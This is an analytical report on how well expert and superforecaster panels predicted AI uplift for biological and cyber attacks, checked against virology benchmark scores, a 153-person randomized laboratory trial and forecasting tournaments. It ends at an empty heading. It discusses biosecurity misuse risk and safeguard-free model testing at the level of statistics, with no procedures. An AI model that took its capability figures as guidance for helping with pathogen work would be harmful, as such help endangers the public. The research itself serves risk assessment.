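# How expert estimates of AI uplift and attack-step difficulty compared with later trials, benchmarks and misuse

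## What experts were asked, and how an answer is checked

AI uplift is how much more successful people would be at a harmful task, such as making a virus or breaking into a computer network, with access to an AI model than the same people would be with the internet alone. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), the software behind chat assistants. Since 2024, panels of biologists, security specialists and generalist forecasters have given numerical estimates of uplift, the relative difficulty of attack steps, and the likelihood of an attack.

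Until recently, nobody could check these estimates. Researchers can now compare some of them with evidence from a benchmark taken by both virologists and models, a randomized laboratory trial with 153 beginners, simulated network attacks, and real incidents. Models reached specialist level on written virology problems years earlier than experts expected, but they helped beginners with laboratory work less than experts expected. Whether these differences are forecasting errors depends on exactly what the experts were asked and what the researchers measured.

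### Why the hardest step gets so much attention

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from specialists where data are scarce. Biological attacks provide very little data because they are rare and nobody can stage one as a test. Analysts can instead split an attack into steps, ask specialists what fraction of people would complete each one, and multiply the fractions.

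In an invented pathway of three steps, 90% of the people who start complete the first step, 80% of those complete the second, and 5% of those complete the third, so 3.6% succeed overall. A tool that made the first step certain would raise overall success to 4%, while a tool that raised the third step's success rate from 5% to 25% would raise overall success to 18%. The third step is the bottleneck step, where most attempts would fail and help would therefore matter most.

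Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds a full model of this sort for attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. Expected deaths per year are the product of six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, the share who would want to try in a given year, the probability that a release grows into an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. His central estimates are that the pool includes about 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and that 1% of them could make the virus, which gives 200,000 people. Raising that share by ten percentage points gives 2.2 million and, if the other factors stay the same, multiplies expected deaths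 from that group by eleven. An error in one elicited percentage therefore changes the group's expected deaths by the same proportion.

Multiplying the steps' success rates works only if each rate is for people who completed the earlier steps. Several reviewers of Righetti's draft pointed out that someone who can succeed in the laboratory is probably better than average at the other steps too, so he raised the later rate. Many of his interviewees also resisted the idea of one decisive barrier and preferred to think of several layers of defence, each with gaps. A step can therefore be more or less of a bottleneck, and the specialists do not all agree on where the bottleneck lies. Righetti grades the laboratory work "hard", but with medium agreement and limited evidence.

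### Four kinds of judgment

Some of the inputs to that model came from the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (the 2025 FRI survey). The respondents were 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. Surveys like this one mix questions that sound alike but need quite different evidence to answer.

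Capability timing is the date by which a model will reach a stated level of performance. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of hard questions on what went wrong in virology experiments. Researchers can check such a forecast directly by running models on the benchmark and comparing the date one reaches that level with the forecast date. They can also easily rerun a benchmark on each new model, whereas a new trial needs new participants. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million, compared with $1.9 million for the Active Site trial, in which 153 novices did laboratory tasks with or without language models.

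Step difficulty is the share of a stated group of people who would complete a step without AI in a stated time. Righetti cites an earlier exercise in which twelve experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of succeeding at the laboratory stage and highly skilled people a 55–75% chance. Randomized trials can test such estimates. Researchers assign participants by chance to groups, called arms, and treat the arms differently in only one respect. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in talent, schooling and persistence, so a difference in outcome larger than chance would produce comes from the treatment. Uplift trials usually have an Internet arm, with ordinary web access, and an LLM arm, with web access plus language models. The success rate in the Internet arm measures step difficulty.

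Uplift compares the success rates of the two arms, either as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. If 1% of the Internet arm and 11% of the LLM arm succeed, uplift is ten percentage points, or a ratio of 11. If the rates are 30% and 40%, uplift is again ten points, but the ratio is only 1.33. Multiplying the percentage-point difference by the size of the group gives the number of extra people who succeed, while the ratio gives the factor by which the risk from that group grows. An expert who predicts a rise from 10% to 20%, when the trial shows 5% and 10%, gets the ratio right but predicts ten points of uplift instead of five. Ratios also become unstable when hardly anyone in the Internet arm succeeds, since one person more or fewer can double or halve them.

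Attack likelihood is the probability that somebody carries out an attack. The median expert in the 2025 FRI survey put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a model had matched the top team on the VCT. The second figure is a conditional forecast, which nobody can test until its condition is met. Only the record of incidents is evidence about either number, and it is weak evidence, because a single year without such an epidemic is almost as probable at 1.5% as at 0.3%.

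A panel can predict benchmark results well and trial results badly, or the reverse. A benchmark score measures the model alone, while a trial, as METR points out, measures the model's capability together with the participants' ability to use it. A panel that correctly predicted the date of a VCT result may therefore still misjudge the difference between a trial's two arms.

### What has to match

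A forecast can be fairly compared with a result only if both concern the same people, task, time limit, materials, model version and safeguards. In most comparisons, at least one of these differs.

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists for uplift studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners with experience of these studies, who described using students or professionals as stand-ins, whose motives and constraints differ from a real attacker's. Participants' skill with AI matters as well as their skill with the task. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but possibly a good deal for the same person six months later. A related confusion is whether a forecast should predict how well people use a model during the weeks of a trial or how well they will use it after several years of practice,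 which is often what policymakers want to know.

A trial needs a narrow task, but real attackers have many routes. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on pathways nobody studied.

The estimates depend heavily on how much time is allowed. In the survey data that Righetti used, the median respondent gave bachelor's graduates a laboratory success rate of 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Comparing the twelve-month figure with the result of a three-month trial would make the experts look almost nine times too high, even if their three-month estimate were exactly right.

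The materials a trial provides determine which factor of a risk model its result can inform. The Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not include acquiring materials or setting up. Its result is therefore relevant to Righetti's laboratory success rate, but provides almost no evidence about his separate factor for obstacles outside the laboratory.

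Model version and safeguards are conditions with little precedent in older trials, because a language model can change halfway through a study and a drug does not. According to METR, developers launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that the same model began to refuse requests it had earlier carried out, and that the researchers no longer had access to the old version. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so their LLM arm had access that ordinary customers may not have. A forecast about public products therefore concerns a different treatment from the one they tested.

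Finally, participants assigned to work without AI must actually do so. Search engines now place AI-written answers above their links, and participants in the Internet-only arm can easily find a chatbot. If they use AI and it does help, the measured uplift shrinks, and experts who expected uplift look less accurate than they were.

Mismatches between the question experts answered and the trial used to check it can add up, as an invented example shows. A panel estimates that 40% of computer science graduates, given twelve weeks and a model without safeguards, would complete a certain step of a network attack. A trial gives first-year students from all subjects four weeks and the public version of the model, and 15% complete the step. The panel appears to be wrong by 25 points. A second trial uses graduates, twelve weeks and a model without safeguards, as the question specified, and 38% complete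 the step. The panel was therefore wrong by only 2 points, and the other 23 came from the first trial's different conditions. Mismatches can also make a panel look more accurate than it was, if a trial is harder than the question in one respect and easier in another and the result happens to match the estimate.

### Scoring a forecast

Even when the conditions of the forecast and the trial match, the error can be measured in more than one way. Suppose a forecaster predicts what share of a trial's LLM arm will finish a task. Her median is 20%, and she sees one chance in ten that the result falls below 5% (her 10th percentile) and one in ten that it exceeds 45% (her 90th percentile). The actual result is 12%.

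The simplest score is the distance between median and outcome in percentage points, here 8. It is easy to understand, but it treats all parts of the scale alike, which is a drawback for rare successes. A forecast of 1% when the truth is 0.1% is only 0.9 points off, yet it would make a risk estimate calculated by multiplying probabilities ten times too high. Log-odds error avoids this problem. It is the difference between the natural logarithms of the forecast and actual odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The error is 2.3 for the forecast of 1% against 0.1%, but only 0.4 for a forecast of 50% against an outcome of 40%, a miss of ten points. The forecaster with the median of 20% has a log-odds error of about 0.6, because her odds were 1.8 times the actual odds. The error cannot be calculated when nobody in an arm succeeds, which can happen in small trials of hard tasks,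 because zero has no logarithm.

Neither score reflects how sure she was. Her range from 5% to 45% is an 80% interval, and it contains the outcome. Coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the outcome over many questions, and for well-calibrated 80% intervals it should be near 80%. One question is very little evidence about coverage, and a forecaster can raise coverage by making every interval very wide.

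The quantile loss, also called pinball loss, rewards accuracy and penalises both false precision and needless width. For a forecast *x* of the quantile *q* and an outcome *y*, the loss is

*q*(*y* − *x*) if *y* ≥ *x*, and (1 − *q*)(*x* − *y*) if *y* < *x*.

A lower loss is better. For a 90th percentile, an outcome above the forecast adds nine times as much loss as an outcome the same distance below it, because outcomes above it should be rare. A forecaster minimizes her expected loss by reporting the quantile she actually believes. If *F*(*x*) is her own probability that the outcome will be at or below *x*, her expected loss changes with *x* at the rate *F*(*x*) − *q*, so it is smallest at her true quantile, where *F*(*x*) = *q*.

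In the example, the penalty is 0.1 × (12 − 5) = 0.7 for her 10th percentile, 0.5 × (20 − 12) = 4.0 for her median and 0.1 × (45 − 12) = 3.3 for her 90th percentile, for a total of 8.0. A second forecaster gives the same median but puts his 10th and 90th percentiles at 18% and 22%. His penalties are 0.9 × (18 − 12) = 5.4, 4.0 and 0.1 × (22 − 12) = 1.0, for a total of 10.4. Both medians miss the outcome by 8 percentage points, but he scores worse because his range was too narrow to include it.

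Parry, Williams and colleagues used a score of this kind in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial before seeing them (the companion forecast). They ranked all 77 on twelve questions with known answers, using "s-scores", which are scoring rules for quantile forecasts. Individual rankings matter because a panel's median can hide wide disagreement. The answers on laboratory success rates that Righetti plots span several orders of magnitude, and a median near the truth in such a panel is no evidence that any given member knew the answer.

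### When the result is itself uncertain

All of this assumes the outcome is known, but a trial only estimates it from a limited number of people. Suppose 8 of 80 people (10%) succeed in an Internet arm and 12 of 80 (15%) succeed in the LLM arm, a measured uplift of five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that uplift, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials, runs from about −5 to +15 points. A forecast of 25 points was wrong. Forecasts of zero and 12 points are both inside the interval, so the trial doesn't show whether either is right. With 2,000 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 7 points. Forecasts of zero and 12 would then both be wrong, and a forecast of five would get some credit.

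Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on how many people take part and how often they succeed. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per arm, which would give 90% power if 18.8% of the Internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm succeeded. With arms of that size, fewer than one trial in four would find a statistically significant difference if the true success rates were 10% and 15%. A small trial can therefore find no significant difference whether the tool is useless or moderately useful. The confidence interval better shows which forecasts the result has ruled out.

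Most of the panels' judgments about biological and cyber attacks can now be compared with some test result, though the tests vary considerably in strength.

| Elicited judgment | Who gave it | Result that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| When a model will outperform a top team of virologists on the VCT | Experts and superforecasters in the 2025 FRI survey | Model scores on the VCT, by date |
| Share of novices who finish the core laboratory tasks with the internet alone | The 77 respondents of Parry and colleagues | Internet arm of the Active Site trial |
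| How much language models add to that share | The same 77 respondents | Difference between the arms of the Active Site trial |
| Which laboratory steps are hardest | Interviewees and survey respondents of Righetti | Internet-arm success rates, task by task |
| Which steps of a cyber attack are hardest, and how much AI helps with them | Panels of security specialists | Simulated network attacks and reported intrusions |
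| Annual probability of a large human-caused epidemic | Respondents of both Forecasting Research Institute surveys | Record of incidents |

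## When models reached specialist level in virology troubleshooting

The clearest case of experts underestimating AI is the Virology Capabilities Test. In the winter of 2024–25, most members of a panel of biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters thought no model would outperform a top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, matched such a team.

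### The test and its scores

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built the VCT to measure practical skill, which exam-style benchmarks mostly miss. The test's questions often include an image, and some ask what to do next rather than what went wrong. Much of the knowledge they test is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice or demonstration and find it hard to write down.

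According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts edited each question in a double-blind review, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. They cover dual-use methods, which can help make a vaccine or a weapon. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

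Virologists with internet access answered only questions in their declared areas of expertise and averaged 22.1%. On the full test, o3 scored 43.8%. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and outperformed 81%.

The virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own field, partly because of how the test was marked. In the multiple-response format, a candidate has to select all the correct answers from a list, so one misjudged statement can make the whole answer wrong. If every question had five statements, a candidate who judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵). At 85% per statement, the score would be about 44%. The model scored double the virologists' average, but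 its advantage in judging individual statements may have been much smaller.

The answer key also reflects consensus, since the "correct" answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected, while the leading models were surprisingly good at it, probably because their training text contains the views of many specialists. A model can therefore beat a virologist on the VCT by agreeing with other virologists. This is useful to someone who needs advice, but it doesn't show that the model knows more than the field. In the few cases where the models consistently disagreed with the key, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

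### What the panel forecast

The 46 experts in the 2025 FRI survey came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. Most had a doctorate. The 22 superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to TIME, the polling ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

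Respondents considered thirteen scenarios in which language models had acquired a new capability, and forecast when models would meet the performance measure in each. The VCT threshold is the score of the best of five teams of virologists, which is much harder to beat than a typical virologist's score. Team members can correct one another's mistakes, and the best of five teams will usually score above the team average. If team scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the best of five would on average score about nine points above the mean.

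The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median survey respondent did not expect a model to reach specialist level in virology troubleshooting until after 2030. Both experts and superforecasters expected models to take until 2030 to reach particular capabilities that would raise the risk of an epidemic. Across all the capabilities in the survey, most experts thought models would probably reach them between 2030 and 2040.

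Respondents had linked the VCT threshold to a large rise in epidemic risk, so the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then measured how teams of virologists did on the test, as a baseline. They found that o3 had matched the top performers by April 2025, within five months of the first survey responses. The median forecast was therefore about five years or more too late.

The exact date is uncertain for two reasons. The best of five teams is a noisy standard, because the best of five other teams might have scored several points higher or lower. The forecasting question was also about *outperforming* the best team, while the Forecasting Research Institute describes o3 as matching it. But later models scored several points higher than o3, so a somewhat stricter reading would move the date by months, perhaps a year, and most of the forecast's error would remain.

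Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio researcher whose team tested the models, also co-authored the survey. The major AI developers share the VCT through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to *Biological weapons development* on TakeOverBench, an online tracker of benchmark results. They can therefore probably check the scores, which makes his dual role less of a concern.

The Forecasting Research Institute thought models had probably met a second threshold, which was strong performance on long-form questions about creating a biological threat. It did not claim the same for the rest of the thirteen thresholds. One of these required a model to enable 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, which only a trial with people could establish.

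The VCT result is good evidence that the panel was badly wrong about the VCT, but weaker evidence about its other dates. Events in 2025 can show that a forecast of "after 2030" was too late, but we can't learn before the 2030s whether such a forecast was correct or too early. Any tally made now will therefore contain errors in only one direction. One or two failures out of thirteen is not the panel's error rate, because the other eleven forecasts may still prove wrong.

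### Did they misjudge progress, or the present?

TIME took the result as a sign that forecasters did not understand how fast AI was progressing. The forecasters may instead have had a reasonable idea of the pace but misjudged what models could already do. Scores for models from before, during and after the polling help distinguish between these explanations. The scores come from SecureBio, TakeOverBench and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published alongside the benchmark.

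| Model | Release | VCT score | Share of virologists outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 19% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | 89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31% | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | – |

GPT-4o can rank near the median virologist despite scoring 19%, below the virologists' average of 22.1%, because the score and the percentile are calculated differently. The 19% covers the whole test, while the percentile compares the model with each virologist on that person's questions. A few very good virologists can also pull the average above the median. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on biology evaluations, also described GPT-4o as matching the median virologist in a narrow area of expertise. SecureBio identifies an earlier model, Gemini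 1.5 Pro in February 2024, as the first to beat the median virologist.

So when the panel answered, models had been better than a typical specialist at this task for about a year, and o1 was better than nearly nine in ten. They already matched an excellent individual, but may not yet have matched an excellent team. The Forecasting Research Institute says they did so in the months after the survey, but o3's result only sets the latest possible date, and a weaker model might have matched the best team earlier.

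A rough calculation shows that a misjudged rate of progress can explain little of the error in the median forecast, which was "after 2030". If o1's 35% is the starting point and o3's 43.8% is the threshold, the gap was 8.8 points. A respondent who knew both numbers and still answered "after 2030" would have had to expect gains of less than two points a year. Between April 2025 and June 2026 the best score rose by about ten points, to roughly 54%. That is nearly nine points a year, about five times as fast, and would have closed the gap around the end of 2025.

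The calculation is crude, since points on a test are not equally hard to gain and the teams may not have answered the same questions as o3. Progress was also uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, released in the last week of February 2025, scored 31% and 28%, both below o1. Anyone following the scores that month would have seen a plateau and might reasonably have added a year or two to the estimate, but adding five would have been much harder to justify.

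Respondents may also have overestimated the virologists. Suppose a respondent guessed that the best team would score 80%, which is plausible for specialists answering questions in their own field with internet access. Even if she knew that o1 scored 35% and correctly expected models to gain nearly nine points a year, she would have forecast that they needed more than five years to catch up, until early 2030. Overestimating the virologists could therefore produce almost the same forecast as the panel's, without any error about AI. The low human scores surprised even SecureBio, which had built the test. The published forecasts give only a date, so they cannot show how much of the miss came from each source. Asking a panel to estimate the current scores of models and humans, as well as the date, would be an easy way to find out.

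Some anecdotal evidence suggests that specialists had not kept up with what the models could do. After the virologists had finished the VCT, SecureBio asked some of them whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not currently use language models in their work. They were test-takers, not members of the survey panel, but people who do not use a tool are poorly placed to judge how good it already is. This cannot be the whole explanation either, because the superforecasters also predicted the milestone too late, and a lack of AI use in virology laboratories does not explain their forecasts.

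The forecasters seem to have been wrong mostly because they didn't know how well models already did and how poorly individual specialists did, and partly because they underestimated progress.

### Whether they could have known

The best defence of the panel is that its members could not have looked these numbers up. SecureBio published the VCT results in April 2025, two months after polling ended, and respondents did not know that SecureBio was testing models on the benchmark. The baselining study came even later, so respondents were forecasting when a model would overtake five teams whose scores did not yet exist.

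This is a fair reason for not knowing the answer, but it doesn't justify a median after 2030. A forecaster who has no idea where models stand should take seriously the possibility that they have already passed the threshold or are about to, and this should have pulled the date earlier. Instead, the typical respondent gave less than even odds that models had already passed it or would do so before 2030.

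Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice benchmarks related to biological risk had saturated quickly, meaning that models scored so close to full marks that the tests no longer distinguished between them. Models were mostly below the expert baselines on these tests in early 2023 and clearly above them a couple of years later. The VCT had not saturated, as one would expect of a test built from questions that are hard to answer with a web search. Still, someone who knew only the record of the other tests would have had reason to suspect that a new virology benchmark would last two or three years, not six.

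The VCT was supposed to differ from other benchmarks because it tests tacit knowledge. Many biologists believed that the text on which models train lacked such knowledge, which was a sensible hypothesis in 2024. The VCT results count against it, at least for the tacit knowledge that a person can put into a question with a picture. Finding out whether the rest matters more at the laboratory bench requires evidence from people doing experiments.

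### Forecasts on benchmarks that everyone could see

If unfamiliarity with the test were the main problem, forecasters should do much better on well-known benchmarks with public scores. An earlier tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, provides a check. In it, 169 people, including superforecasters and subject specialists, made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

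Three of the benchmarks in the tournament were MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Models scored significantly higher on each than participants had anticipated, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. All three benchmarks were public and participants could look up how models were doing, so their error must have been largely about how fast models would improve.

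That weakens the panel's defence in the VCT case. Unfamiliarity with a benchmark can make a forecast worse, but people also expected too little when they could see the scores. The 2025 respondents' forecasts would likely still have been too late if SecureBio had shown them o1's result, though probably by much less.

In the 2022 results, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the subject specialists did, although the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. One plausible reason superforecasters did worse on AI is that good generalists rely on the historical rate of change. This works well in geopolitics, where forecasts of dramatic change are usually wrong, but badly when a technology is speeding up.

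More recent forecasts seem to have the same bias. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent benchmark performance that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This judgment is interim, so it deserves less weight than the final scores from 2022.

These cases are less independent than they look. Scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all rose because language models in general improved faster than people expected after 2022, and the same improvement raised VCT scores. The 68 respondents who predicted too late a date on one question also should not be counted as 68 separate failures. The record supports the claim that panels have tended to expect AI benchmark milestones later than they happened, but it does not justify a standard correction, such as subtracting five years from every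 date.

### Where models stood in 2026

By 2026 comparing models with individual virologists was no longer informative, because the best models outscored all of them. In April SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT and became the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outperform every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations in June, scored approximately 54%, according to a footnote in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

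OpenAI had switched off its external filters for biological content in both assessments. A model that refuses to answer can score low on questions it is able to solve. On a related SecureBio test about dangerous human pathogens, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Changes in the raw scores of public products over time would therefore partly reflect safety policy. The 2025 panel answered a question about capability, so the unfiltered score is the right one to use.

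GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher than any human expert on SecureBio's three other knowledge benchmarks. SecureBio's own scientists tested a version without the usual refusals and found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, but still needed human input because its judgment and perspective were limited. The model scored 54% on the VCT, so it still got nearly half of the test wrong. "Specialist level" describes how a model compares with people on the same questions, so a model can reach it while making many mistakes if the people make more.

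Specialists kept their lead for longer on other laboratory tests. AI Frontiers reported two comparisons from April 2025 on benchmarks about common laboratory protocols, the written procedures for experiments. On ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78% and human experts averaged 79%. On BioLP-bench, which is harder, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% and experts averaged 38%. In the same weeks, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on the VCT.

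Experts were still ahead on a version of ProtocolQA in early 2026, when OpenAI reported a score of 43.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and an expert baseline of 54%. The expert baseline had fallen from 79% in the earlier comparison, so the question format or the choice of experts must have changed, and the lower model score doesn't show that models got worse. The experts' lead was one point in the earlier comparison and ten in the later one.

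The contrast with the VCT probably reflects how well the experts did as much as how well the models did. Virologists scored 22% on the VCT, which rewards knowing what many different specialists would say about an obscure problem. That suits a model trained on the writing of all of them. Experts did far better on ProtocolQA, so a model needed a much higher score to overtake them. A panel asked in 2024 when AI would "match experts at troubleshooting" could therefore have given a date that was years too late for one test and not yet wrong for another.

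## How much models helped novices in the laboratory

In the laboratory, by contrast, forecasters overestimated how much models would help novices. The median respondent in the companion forecast expected 27% of novices with models to finish the Active Site trial's core tasks. Only 5% did, a slightly lower share than among novices without models.

The forecasters predicted the outcome of this specific trial, so the comparison avoids most of the mismatches found in other checks. They misjudged how much existing models would help novices. A wrong guess about the pace of AI progress cannot explain this error, because the models in the trial were already available when the forecasters answered.

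### How the trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. Most were undergraduates from the Boston area. Half studied a biological science, about a third studied another technical subject, and the rest studied the humanities or other subjects. In this trial, a novice was someone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

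An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to the Internet arm and 77 to the LLM arm. Both arms could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked the Internet arm from using language models, including the AI answers in search results. The LLM arm could also use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 from 7 August, all without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to an arm.

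Three of the trial's five tasks formed its core: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Together they model reverse genetics, the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The primary endpoint, the result the investigators had agreed in advance to judge the trial by, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

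Assessors did not know which arm each sample came from. Participants submitted their work under code names, and two coordinators with no role in the assessment collected the samples from both arms into one mixed set. This prevents biased marking, but participants knew whether they had a chatbot, so the arms could still have differed in effort.

After the trial ended, but before anyone had compared the arms, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because participants had received less starting material than the original threshold was based on. A lower threshold can only add successes, so this change cannot explain why the forecasts were too high.

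The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the major AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. Its members would presumably prefer a finding that their products do not help novices make viruses. Hong and colleagues report that they consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. A registered endpoint and blinded assessors leave little room to produce a convenient result afterwards, but choices made beforehand, such as the difficulty of the tasks and the number of weeks allowed, can still make an effect easier or harder to find.

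### Nine people finished

In the LLM arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the Internet arm. The risk ratio, which is the LLM arm's rate divided by the Internet arm's, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These counts alone are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

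Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which measures only evidence that the models helped, and got a *P* value of 0.76. If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the LLM arm would occur about three times in four.

One more finisher in the LLM arm would have made the two rates practically equal, and two more would have put the LLM arm ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* (2026) acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

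Dropouts and cheating seem to have had little effect on the results. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as failures. Without them, the ratio is 0.80. Four people in the Internet arm admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

The trial contains more information than nine finishers, because most participants got part of the way. The LLM arm had a slightly higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps within each task. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which in outline is

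log(*p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ⱼ + *s*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ*L*ᵢ.

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that person *i* succeeds at task *j*, *a*ⱼ is higher for easier tasks, *s*ᵢ is the person's general skill, and *L*ᵢ is 1 in the LLM arm and 0 in the Internet arm. *b*ⱼ is the effect of LLM access on task *j*. The model assumes the five effects are related, so results from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes. It uses 765 results (153 people times five tasks) instead of 153.

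The pooled estimate is that language models multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the primary result by coincidence.) The same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32 for finishing the whole core sequence, the outcome the forecasters made predictions about. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.69 to 2.35, and the probability that it is above 1 is 78%.

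The raw count suggests that the AI models slightly hindered novices, while the pooled estimate suggests that they helped modestly. The pooled estimate is probably the better guide to their effect, since it uses far more of the data and several versions of the statistical model gave similar answers. But the investigators devised that model after seeing the results, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. It also gives a more than one-in-five chance that the AI models had no effect on completion or reduced it.

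### What the forecasters had expected

Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about the trial in August 2025, and the institute organised the companion forecast before the results were known. It mainly asked the 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict what percentage of participants in each arm would complete all three core tasks.

Parry and colleagues report a median forecast of 12% for the Internet arm and 27% for the LLM arm. Superforecasters were closest to the result, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest away, with 30% and 40%. Biosecurity experts were in between. Of the fifteen most accurate respondents over twelve questions, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. The size of the gap between the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

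When deciding how many people to recruit, the investigators themselves assumed that 18.8% of the Internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would finish. They combined success rates for each task, expecting that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production. Without that assumption, the Internet figure would have been 13%.

| Source of the estimate | Internet arm | Log-odds error | LLM arm | Log-odds error | Implied gain in points | Implied ratio |
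|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 0.7 | 27% | 1.9 | 15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 0.2 | 16% | 1.2 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 1.8 | 40% | 2.5 | 10 | 1.33 |
| Investigators' planning assumption | 18.8% | 1.2 | 40.4% | 2.5 | 21.6 | 2.15 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | – | 5.2% | – | −1.4 | 0.79 |

For both arms, the people who designed the tasks and ran the pilots were further off than the median respondent. Their numbers were planning assumptions, which also reflect the size of effect a team wants to be able to detect, and assuming a large effect makes an affordable trial look adequate. It would therefore be unfair to treat the numbers purely as a forecast. Still, Hong and colleagues say the work proved considerably harder for novices than pilot testing and expert consultation had suggested.

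All four estimates were too high for both arms and further off for the LLM arm, but the source of the error differs between groups. A forecaster who misjudged only the novices, and not what AI adds, would have about the same log-odds error in both arms. The virologists come fairly close to this pattern, because 1.8 of their error of 2.5 in the LLM arm already appears in the Internet arm. They mostly overestimated how well novices would do with a search engine and videos. Superforecasters judged the novices well, and nearly all of their error came from overestimating how much the models would help.

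### Which forecasts the result rules out

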